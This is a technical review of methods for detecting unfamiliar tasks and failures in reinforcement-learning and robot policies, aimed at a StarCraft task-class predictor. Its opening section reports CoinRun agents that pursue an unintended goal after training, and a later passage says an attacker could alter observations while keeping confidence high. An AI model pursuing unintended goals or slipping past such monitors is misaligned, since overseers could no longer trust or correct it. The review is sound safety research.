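The closest controlled test of this problem used confidence in actions rather than in a task class. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied CoinRun, a video game where an agent crosses a level full of obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points.

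In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran to the right and often skipped it. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and at any step it could let the expert choose its action. Each experiment covered 1,000 random seeds.

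The agent draws its action at random from its action probabilities, so the chosen action isn't always the most likely one. It asked for help based on one of five scores:

- the highest action probability
- the highest action logit
- the probability of the chosen action
- the logit of the chosen action
- the entropy of the action probabilities, as in the work of Sedlmeier and colleagues

The thresholds for each score were percentiles of its values in the training levels. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asked for help whenever that probability was lower than in 80% of training steps. The researchers tried many percentiles and compared methods at equal rates of asking, so a method couldn't appear better just because it asked more often.

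The rate of help requests closely matched the percentile used as the threshold, so the 20th percentile led to requests in about 20% of steps. By construction, that threshold flags 20% of steps in the training levels, so the scores barely distinguished the two kinds of level when all steps are counted together. The comparison is rough because the expert's help changed what happened later in each run.

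With any of the five scores, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. The scores didn't differ significantly. But the agent made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and it rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asks at the wall because there is no coin there and the level doesn't end as expected. Lack of practice could also explain it, because training levels ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it had rarely stood there with nothing left to collect. Its action probabilities could be uncertain at the wall even if it had never learned to recognize a coin.

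Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked better than asking based on any of the five scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests come earlier, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. The researchers measured how useful the requests were and reported no AUROC for telling levels with moved coins from ordinary levels. An alarm at the far wall correctly flags an unfamiliar level, but only after the agent has made its mistake.

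They also tried Deep-SVDD, a detector that learns to fit familiar inputs inside the smallest possible sphere and flags inputs far from its center. It barely beat the action scores when given raw images. It did better with the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking at random. Its requests were spread throughout the level, and they found no correlation between these requests and the coin's appearance.

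### Did the agent's features represent the coin?

To see how much better the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels. Each helper decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should act. One received the raw image, and the other received the agent's internal features.

| Helper's input | Requests with the coin visible | Requests without it |
|---|---|---|
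| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Both helpers got the coin more often than any other method, including the expert playing alone. Neither is a practical detector, because each had to train on the unfamiliar levels in advance.

The helper with the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so this strategy worked well without any information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. Running right had always been enough to earn the reward, so the agent did not need to learn what a coin looks like.

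Similarly, Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the output of their agents' critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels.

Other results suggest that the agents may have had some information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident, and their agents hit it slightly more often. Similarly, the standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline meant to show how often an agent picks it up in passing.

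The helpers' behavior is also indirect evidence. A helper that does well by asking near ledges gains little from using a faint coin signal, even if the features contain one. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to determine from the features alone whether a coin is visible.

Changing the training levels can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, the agents became much better at reaching moved coins. The StarCraft equivalent would be to include a few training battles with the Reflected formation. But someone has to foresee the change, and the added battles make the new formation familiar instead of making the detector better at noticing it.

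### A similar test for a class predictor

The mechanism behind the CoinRun result should also apply to class predictors, but the effect may be larger or smaller. TRAMA's predictor learns from cluster labels, not from reward, so it may keep information that a policy would discard, or discard information that a policy would keep. It also has a running summary of the battle, which Langosco and colleagues' agents lacked, so it might register changes that take several steps to become visible.

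To test this, someone could keep a trained mix and formation but change something else, such as the enemies' speed or the noise in the agents' observations. During each battle they would record confidence, the predictor's running summary and the raw observations. For the analysis, they could use what *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* calls an oracle, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features and tested on features it hasn't seen. The oracle can't serve as a detector because its training requires unfamiliar examples, but it gives a rough upper limit on how well detectors using the same features can perform.

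With one oracle for the running summaries and another for the observation histories, the results would show where the information disappears:

| Observations reveal the change | Summary reveals it | Confidence reveals it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The detector can work |
| Yes | Yes | No | The last layer ignores the change |
| Yes | No | No | The predictor has discarded it |
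| No | No | No | The agents can't observe it |

The test battles should differ from the ones used to train the oracles. Neighboring steps in a battle are so similar that an oracle could otherwise recognize the particular battle instead of the change.

Even if the summary contains the information, a detector may fail to use it. In tests on four image classifiers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing the right directions requires knowing the change in advance.

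### Changes that single observations miss

Changes in an environment's dynamics, meaning how it responds to actions, can be hard to see in any one observation. Suppose a weak push normally moves a robot one meter and a strong push moves it two. On a rougher floor, the strong push moves it only one meter. The robot's positions and the distance it moved are all normal, and only the combination of a strong push and a one-meter movement is unusual.

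Danesh and Fern (2021) tested detectors on seven simulated control problems in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. Partway through a run, they introduced one of four sensor faults or one of four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or different gravity. They avoided changes that would make the policy crash immediately, since those are trivial to detect. The policies still performed worse after the changes. In a lunar landing game, for example, average reward fell from 213.5 to 81.0 when the engines' power changed.

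Danesh and Fern's detectors predicted future observations and measured the error. Averaged over four prediction models, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the control problem, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed dynamics. Predicting one step ahead worked poorly for slowly drifting sensors, but predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped. Memory helped too. On one problem, the AUROC was 0.89 with a recurrent model and 0.78 with a similar model that received a fixed window of recent observations. The detectors raised false alarms in roughly 10% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern consider too many for practical use.

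A change can also affect only the order of events. For example, two hypothetical series of sensor errors, +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1, +1, −1, −1, contain the same values in a different order, so a detector that scores each error separately can't distinguish them. Nasvytis and colleagues built tests of this kind by training policies with random noise that was independent at each step, then making the noise correlated over time without changing its strength.

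A leading detector based on one-step prediction had an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state. On a plain series of noise with no task, it performed at chance (0.51). The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, which calculates statistics over the last ten steps, did better in nearly all of these tests. But the one-step detector usually did better on older tests with severe changes to actions or forces. For severe action noise in a pole-balancing task, its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for DEXTER.

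The newest of these benchmarks, by Mittag and colleagues, tests eight detectors on nine faults in the lunar landing game. The table gives the results of the best detector for six of the faults. Each fault began 334 steps before the end of a run, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Best AUROC | Average delay of that detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 0.999 | 0.1 steps |
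| All movements enlarged | 0.927 | 297 steps |
| Stuck engine control | 0.919 | 45 steps |
| Movements gradually enlarged | 0.869 | 326 steps |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 323 steps |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 steps |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real state from a few steps earlier and looks normal by itself. Smaller changes are also harder to detect. The best detector's AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but fell to 0.608 when they were 1.15 times their normal size.

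The delays are long partly because the threshold is cautious, set at the highest score in a held-out set of familiar data. For enlarged movements, another detector had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised its alarm after 27 steps on average.

Mittag and colleagues also show how a test can overstate a detector's accuracy. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.901 when they compared scores after a fault with scores from before it. But its scores tended to rise late in a run even without a fault, and its AUROC fell to 0.539 when they compared faulty and normal runs at the same time steps. A StarCraft test would also need to compare battles at the same time steps, since confidence on familiar battles changes over time too.

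None of these three benchmarks measured task-class confidence. A class predictor with memory could respond to changed dynamics or correlated noise, but only if training had made it sensitive to such patterns. If dynamics never differ between its training classes, learning to tell those classes apart does not require sensitivity to dynamics.

Nobody designed these faults to fool a detector, but someone who can alter a policy's observations might look for changes that cause harm while keeping confidence high. Good results on natural shifts are little evidence of how well a detector would catch such changes. Nasvytis and colleagues warn that failing to detect correlated noise could leave a system open to attack.

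### Predictions that confirm themselves

A policy's class prediction affects its actions, which affect the observations it uses for its next prediction. Suppose a StarCraft team is unfamiliar, but the policy slightly favors class 2. The agents then use the formation they learned for class 2, and what they see starts to resemble a class 2 battle. Confidence could rise above the threshold even though the team is no more familiar than before. This is a hypothesis, and none of the studies discussed here has measured it for task-class confidence.

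*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a related error in models that imitate experts. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the chosen box contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing, it picks a box at random, and its probability that the prize is in that box jumps from 50% to 100% because it treats its own guess as if it were the expert's informed choice.

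The correct calculation ignores the choice of action as evidence and uses only what happens afterwards. For a hidden task θ, an action a and an outcome o, the two versions are:

- mistaken: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the agent chose the action itself, without knowing θ.

In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) use an example with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator tries machine 1 and wins nothing, the probability that machine 1 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. With the mistaken formula it rises to 33%, because the imitator counts its own choice as evidence that the machine is the best.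 In simulations, the imitator tended to keep choosing the machine it had tried first.

The error is small when the observations provide most of the evidence about the task. A StarCraft agent that can see its whole team should therefore be less vulnerable to this error than a Stalker that sees only two Zealots.

TRAMA's training also offers some protection, because its predictor learns from battles that its own agents played. Training therefore penalizes the predictor when a wrong guess leads to misleading observations, but only on familiar tasks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) supports this with a game in which an agent must open a padlock with a 15-digit binary code. A model trained on experts who knew the code made the same error as in the box example, and further training on its own attempts reduced the error.

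Its cluster labels could also contribute to the problem, since they partly reflect what the agents did. If acting on a prediction of class 2 makes a battle more likely to end up in cluster 2, it also makes the prediction more likely to be correct. On SurComb4 the clusters largely matched the team mixes, so any such effect there was probably small.

Experiments have found evidence that behavior can interfere with recognizing a task. *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) tested agents that identify a task from a recorded run. The paper's method and two earlier ones all did worse when the run came from a policy trained on a different task. In a problem where a simulated robot has to run at a target speed, the earlier methods almost failed to identify the task. These agents use a learned description of the task instead of class probabilities.

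Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, explain that a task description can capture how the policy that collected the data tends to act. They train the description to predict what follows each action, which depends on the task, instead of which actions the policy tends to choose.

A policy can also fail to produce the observations that would reveal a change. For example, suppose a system's next state is x′ = ax + bu, where x is the current state and u is the controller's action. If the controller always chooses u = −0.5x, the next state is (a − 0.5b)x. This equals 0.5x both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, so a detector that sees only these data cannot distinguish the two cases. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) calls such changes "invisible".

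An invisible change doesn't alter what happens under the current controller, but a different controller might now do better, or a planned switch to another one might fail. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1979 result by Borkar and Varaiya on controllers that always act on their best estimate of the environment. Such a controller can settle on a wrong model that correctly predicts the results of its own actions, and so never discover a better policy. Trying other actions can reveal the error, but in a StarCraft battle this could mean losing units.

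The experiment suggested earlier for the OOD 1 teams, forcing TRAMA's agents to act on each class in turn, would also test the feedback hypothesis if the experimenter recorded the predictor's class probabilities. If forcing the agents to act on class 3 consistently raises the predicted probability of class 3, the policy's behavior is influencing its confidence. Running the test on both trained and unfamiliar teams would show whether TRAMA's training limits this effect only on familiar tasks.

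## How other detectors compare

No published study appears to compare task-class confidence with other detectors on the same tasks. Na and colleagues compared TRAMA with other ways of training agents, not with other detectors. The available comparisons test related signals, mostly action confidence. Many also measure something other than detection of unfamiliar tasks, such as how well a detector predicts failure or how useful the requests for help it triggers are.

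The closest comparison involves a drone that avoids obstacles by choosing from a fixed list of recorded maneuvers. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) tested two confidence scores, the policy's highest softmax probability and its highest logit, against a detector based on how well the drone flew. All three did about equally well on changes that made the drone fly worse, but the confidence scores also reacted to changes that didn't affect its flying. The scores measure confidence in an action rather than a task class, but the drone's policy resembles TRAMA because it picks one item from a short list and the drone's behavior then follows from that choice.

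### Policy entropy in CoinRun

An early test of action probabilities as a detector also used CoinRun. Sedlmeier and colleagues reasoned that training makes a policy more certain of its actions in situations it has practiced, so high entropy should indicate an unfamiliar situation. They trained each policy on four levels for 2.5 million steps, then compared its entropy on those levels with its entropy on newly generated ones. They repeated this 40 times with different levels but kept only the 8 policies that consistently earned the maximum reward.

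The researchers scored the same game images with two versions of each policy, one saved after its first training update and one after its last. Entropy from the first version had a median AUROC of 0.74 (range 0.71 to 0.78), while entropy from the last had a median of 0.63 (range 0.52 to 0.76). Three detectors trained on the images alone had medians between 0.65 and 0.69, so the fully trained policy's entropy had the lowest median.

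Entropy on the training levels fell during training, as Sedlmeier and colleagues expected. But detection also requires entropy to stay high on new levels. They hypothesize that the network first learns general features of the game's images, which help distinguish familiar levels from new ones, and later concentrates on features that matter for earning reward.

Another possible reason is that running right and jumping over obstacles works on most levels, so a good policy may be rightly certain of its actions on a new level. The policy's entropy may also stay high in some familiar situations because several actions are equally good, for example while the character is in midair.

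The success of the barely trained version is surprising but probably not due to chance. If its entropy were a random function of the image, new levels would have lower entropy than training levels about half the time. All eight AUROCs were above 0.7, which suggests that even one update lowered entropy on the training levels in particular. An early copy of a policy could run alongside the finished one as a detector, but this would require a second network.

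The same experiment would be easy to run on a class predictor by saving copies during training and measuring the AUROC of each. The result might differ because TRAMA's predictor learns from cluster labels, which are least reliable early in training.

### Action scores and Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD, the detector that fits familiar inputs inside a small sphere, scores a new input x by its squared distance from the sphere's center c:

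‖φ(x) − c‖².

Here φ is the network that maps each input to a point. It is trained only on familiar inputs, so it may map unfamiliar ones close to the center.

Danesh and colleagues compared Deep SVDD with their five logit-based scores on YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when to hand control to an expert. It has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. Each policy is trained on one version of an environment and tested on another, such as a larger maze or a harder level. Each step under the expert's control reduces the total reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, so a policy that always uses the expert earns about nothing at α = 1. The benchmark combines results for several values of α into one number.

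The logit-based scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, but none of the 23 methods in the study was the best in more than three. If all 23 were equally good and each winner were random, we would expect about one method to win three or more times, so three wins are weak evidence of a method's quality. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

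These results seem to conflict with the CoinRun help study by Trinh and colleagues, where Deep SVDD using the agent's features beat the action scores. The difference may be due to the kind of change, since in that study only the coin moved, and the agent rarely became unsure of its actions as it ran past the coin. A harder level or a larger maze is more likely to make a policy unsure of its next action when it needs help. Danesh and colleagues similarly conclude that simple scores are often enough when a change mainly affects the agent's behavior rather than how its surroundings look.

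In both studies, random requests, which have an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, can earn more reward than requests based on a real signal. This limits what either study can show about detection. In particular, a high rank on YRC-Bench is not evidence that a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers directly on the test environments to find out how good the decisions could be. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers given the raw observations did better than those given only the policy's features or action probabilities. The researchers take this as a sign that a policy trained only to do its task learns little usable information about its own uncertainty.

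### Ensembles and prediction errors

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a broader comparison that did not include confidence. They tested 15 detectors on six simulated problems, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and a simple version of the game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each problem and introduced four kinds of fault.

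The strongest existing detector that used actions was PEDM, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the error of predictions sampled from the ensemble. The researchers' own detector, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state, and the other uses the next state to predict the one before it. ACTI's score depends on how much better one network fits than the other, relative to the usual difference at that time step. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, and took 1.7 microseconds per step, compared with 222 for PEDM.

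Mittag and colleagues recommend dropping the backward network because a version with only the forward network had a similar AUROC and raised alarms sooner. Most of the measured gain came from simpler choices. Averaging the score over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, comparing it with familiar scores from the same time step added 0.009, and including the action added 0.010. A fair comparison between class confidence and another detector should therefore use the same smoothing and the same kind of threshold for both, since differences in smoothing could otherwise affect the result more than differences in the signal.

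The best signal also depends on the fault. In the earlier lunar lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, a detector based on how common each state was in training did best when an engine control was stuck, while PEDM did best on changed dynamics.

An unfamiliar task doesn't always change the dynamics. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) call a transition out-of-distribution if its probability differs from what it was in training. Their detector learns to reconstruct familiar transitions and flags any transition it reconstructs with a large error. A StarCraft team of five Colossi obeys the same game rules as any other team, so its transitions could count as in-distribution under this definition. The detector might still flag them, because a network that wasn't trained on such a team may reconstruct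 its transitions badly.

### Distance from familiar features

Much recent work on detectors concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Most of these detectors are designed to predict failure, so their results don't show how well they recognize unfamiliar tasks. Their designs could still be useful for a class predictor, since many of the detectors use features the policy has already computed.

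*VLA-FAIL*, by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), uses the Mahalanobis distance. If f is the vector of features for the current observation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in the training data, the score is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

The score accounts for which features normally vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above their means, the score is about 4. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the score is 80, although each value is equally common by itself.

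VLA models plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again. The second signal in VLA-FAIL measures how much the new plan differs from the unused part of the old plan for the same moments. The detector raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLA models on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of failures detected. Like AUROC, it is 1 for a perfect detector, but its chance level depends on how often the policy fails. The last row is an average calculated from their 12 results:

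| Task and policy | Plan consistency | Feature distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Combining the signals wasn't more accurate on average than plan consistency alone, but the two signals catch different failures. Plan consistency works well when the robot moves jerkily, while feature distance works better when it smoothly repeats a failed action. Feature distance also tends to raise an alarm earlier. The combined detector slowed the policies by only 1–2%, and computing the training features beforehand took about an hour. The combined detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its features nor its plans look unusual.

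The choice of policy can reverse a detector's ranking. STAC, an older detector, samples many plans and compares how they are distributed from one moment to the next. It was the best of six detectors with X-VLA on a simulated benchmark, but the worst with π0.5.

Random network distillation measures familiarity by training one network to copy the outputs of a fixed, randomly weighted network on familiar inputs. The two networks' outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, and the difference is the score. FIPER, a failure detector by Römer and colleagues, uses this as its observation score. It also samples a batch of action sequences and uses the entropy of the resulting positions as a second score.

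Römer and colleagues made some runs unfamiliar by changing, for example, the size of blocks or the starting shape of a rope. On average, both scores were higher in familiar runs that failed than in unfamiliar runs that succeeded. That order is right for a failure detector but wrong for a detector of unfamiliar tasks, which should score the unfamiliar runs higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, was 67% for the observation score, 74% for the action score and 78% when an alarm required both. A simpler detector, based on the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features, raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs.

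Results in navigation also support using a policy's own features. *InFeR* (2025) builds its detectors into the policy and reports better detection than separate methods based on density, reconstruction or random network distillation.

### Counting similar situations

*VLAConf*, by Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), estimates how often a situation occurred in successful runs. It gives each training example a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict the list from the policy's features. The best prediction for a situation is the average of its lists, which tends toward zero as the situation recurs, so a large output indicates a rare situation. The average squared value of the best prediction is 1 for a situation that occurred once and about 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times.

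The network also receives the step number, since an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps an object but suspicious afterwards. A final stage uses Platt scaling to turn the scores into probabilities of success. This stage needs both successful and failed runs.

On three sets of simulated tasks with π0.5, VLAConf separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.876. A linear model trained on the same features and run outcomes reached 0.731, and Deep SVDD reached 0.571.

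The gap was much smaller when the researchers used the detectors to choose which runs got expert help. In one set of 300 runs, the policy succeeded 266 times without help. Helping in about 30 of the runs raised this to 284 when they were chosen using VLAConf, 279 using Deep SVDD and 269 at random. The researchers chose the runs using scores from the complete recordings, so a live system might do worse.

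### Training confidence on outcomes

Two of the robot studies tested plain action confidence, and it did badly in both. Huang and colleagues used the action probabilities of a second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, to predict success. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Halfway through a run, the score was 0.176 for action probabilities and 0.107 for VLAConf. The policy succeeded in 77.7% of runs, so predicting 77.7% every time would have scored about 0.173. Poor calibration may partly explain why action probabilities did no better than this constant guess.

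Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, found that the action confidence of a related policy, OpenVLA, ranked failures below successes slightly more often than above them, with an AUROC of 0.449. He then trained the policy to be more confident in successful runs. Each training pair has one moment from a successful run and one from a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the run. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the policy's confidence at the two moments, the loss is

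max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)².

The loss is zero once the successful run's confidence is at least 20 percentage points higher than the other run's. If the confidences are 80% and 75%, the gap is 15 points too small, so the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225.

After this training, the same confidence score had an AUROC of 0.733. The policy's success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs (58, 54 and 53 successes in 100 tests each). That drop could be chance, but changing a controller to improve its alarm does risk lowering its success rate. A linear model that used the unchanged policy's features reached an AUROC of 0.644 without affecting the success rate. Godwin's main confidence score reached 0.739, but the difference was too uncertain to show that CalVLA was better.

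The same loss function could train TRAMA's class predictor to be less confident in battles that the agents lose. Its confidence would then partly depend on how likely the agents are to lose. The predictor might have high confidence against an unfamiliar team that the agents can beat and low confidence in a familiar battle that is going badly.

### Monitors on new tasks

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested a monitor on a task missing from its own training. The monitor is a linear function of the policy's features that estimates the fraction of the task remaining. The score is this estimate minus the fraction that would normally remain at that step. If successful runs last 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate of 80% at that step gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

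The researchers used six simulated tasks. In the second test they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing them. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones:

| Monitor | Signal | Trained on all six tasks | Tested on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar images | 0.874 | 0.661 |
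| logpZO | Unfamiliar features | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Action entropy | Uncertain actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| SAFE | Features, trained on failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Progress probe | Progress | 0.909 | 0.900 |

The two monitors based on familiarity lost most of their ability to predict failure, likely because they scored every run of a new task as unfamiliar, whether it succeeded or not. That would be a fault in a failure detector, but it is what a detector of unfamiliar tasks should do. The progress probe may have the opposite problem, because its score might be similar on new and old tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't report how well any of the scores separated new tasks from old. The policy had trained on all six tasks, so the new ones were new only to the monitors.

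The progress probe takes just 0.026 milliseconds per reading and is trained only on successful runs. But its alarms come late. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it had detected 19% of failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end. Results on a real robot arm varied widely between tasks. For pouring coffee beans, the AUROC for individual moments was 0.26 when the probe had trained on the task and 0.84 when it hadn't. These figures are uncertain because each real task had only 20 test runs.

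### Inferring a change from poor results

Farid and colleagues compared confidence-based detection with a detector that monitors the policy's results, not its inputs or features. This detector requires a policy with a guaranteed level of performance and raises an alarm when results are clearly worse than the guarantee.

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives an upper bound, B, on the policy's average cost in the training distribution. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Cost runs from 0 to 1, where 0 could mean a successful grasp and 1 a failed one. B is the average cost in the training environments plus a margin. The margin shrinks with more training environments and widens the further training has moved the policy from a starting distribution chosen in advance.

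After n runs in new environments, the detector raises an alarm if

average cost − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > B.

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of runs. The chance of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. This bound holds for a single check after a number of runs chosen in advance, so checking after every run would need a stricter threshold. A similar test checks whether the new environments are no harder than the training ones. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown", which is common when the new environments are about as hard as the training ones.

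In one experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a guarantee that it would fail on at most 10% of similar ones. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm. It also raised an alarm when they placed mugs over a much wider area than in training.

Smaller drops in performance take far longer to detect. Suppose TRAMA came with a guarantee that it loses at most 35% of familiar battles, and δ′ is 4%. It lost 72% of its battles with single-type teams, a rate that would trigger an alarm after 12 battles. With the slightly changed teams of OOD 1 it lost 37.5%, so an alarm would take about 2,600 battles. This is partly intended, since Farid and colleagues count a change as out-of-distribution only if it makes the policy do worse.

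The method can't warn before the robot has acted, because it relies on the result of a run, which is available only when the run is over. It also needs several bad results before it can warn, as does the win-rate alarm of Bayes-ToMoP, and this may be unacceptable when each bad result is a crashed drone rather than a dropped bowl.

### Choosing a second signal

The signals have different requirements and weaknesses, so a second one can cover some of what the first misses:

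| Signal | Needs | Main cost | Misses | Useful partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-class confidence | A class predictor | Almost none | New tasks that clearly favor one known class | Feature distance |
| Action confidence | Action probabilities | Almost none | Confident mistakes | Unfamiliar observations |
| Feature distance or Deep SVDD | Features from familiar runs | One pass over the data or a small extra network | Changes that the features ignore | Plan consistency |
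| Prediction error | Recorded states and actions | One or more extra networks | New tasks with familiar dynamics | Task-class confidence |
| Plan consistency | Overlapping plans | Very little | Steady but wrong behavior | Feature distance |
| Progress | Successful runs with a clear end | Almost none | New tasks that go at the usual pace | Unfamiliar observations |
| Confidence trained on outcomes | Failed runs | Collecting failures, possibly a worse policy | Unfamiliar tasks that go well | Feature distance |
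| Results below a guarantee | A proven bound and several finished runs | Failures before the alarm | The first run, and harmless changes | Any signal available during a run |

Among these pairs, VLA-FAIL tested feature distance with plan consistency, and FIPER tested unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions.

For TRAMA, the most natural pair of measures is class confidence, which measures relative fit, and the distance of the predictor's running summary from familiar ones, which measures absolute fit. A Stalker that sees only two Zealots could have low confidence but an ordinary summary, while a team of five Zealots could have high confidence but an unusual summary. In both cases, distance alone is enough to tell whether the task is unfamiliar, so a test of this pair should also include distance by itself, to show whether adding confidence detects more unfamiliar tasks or only adds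 false alarms.
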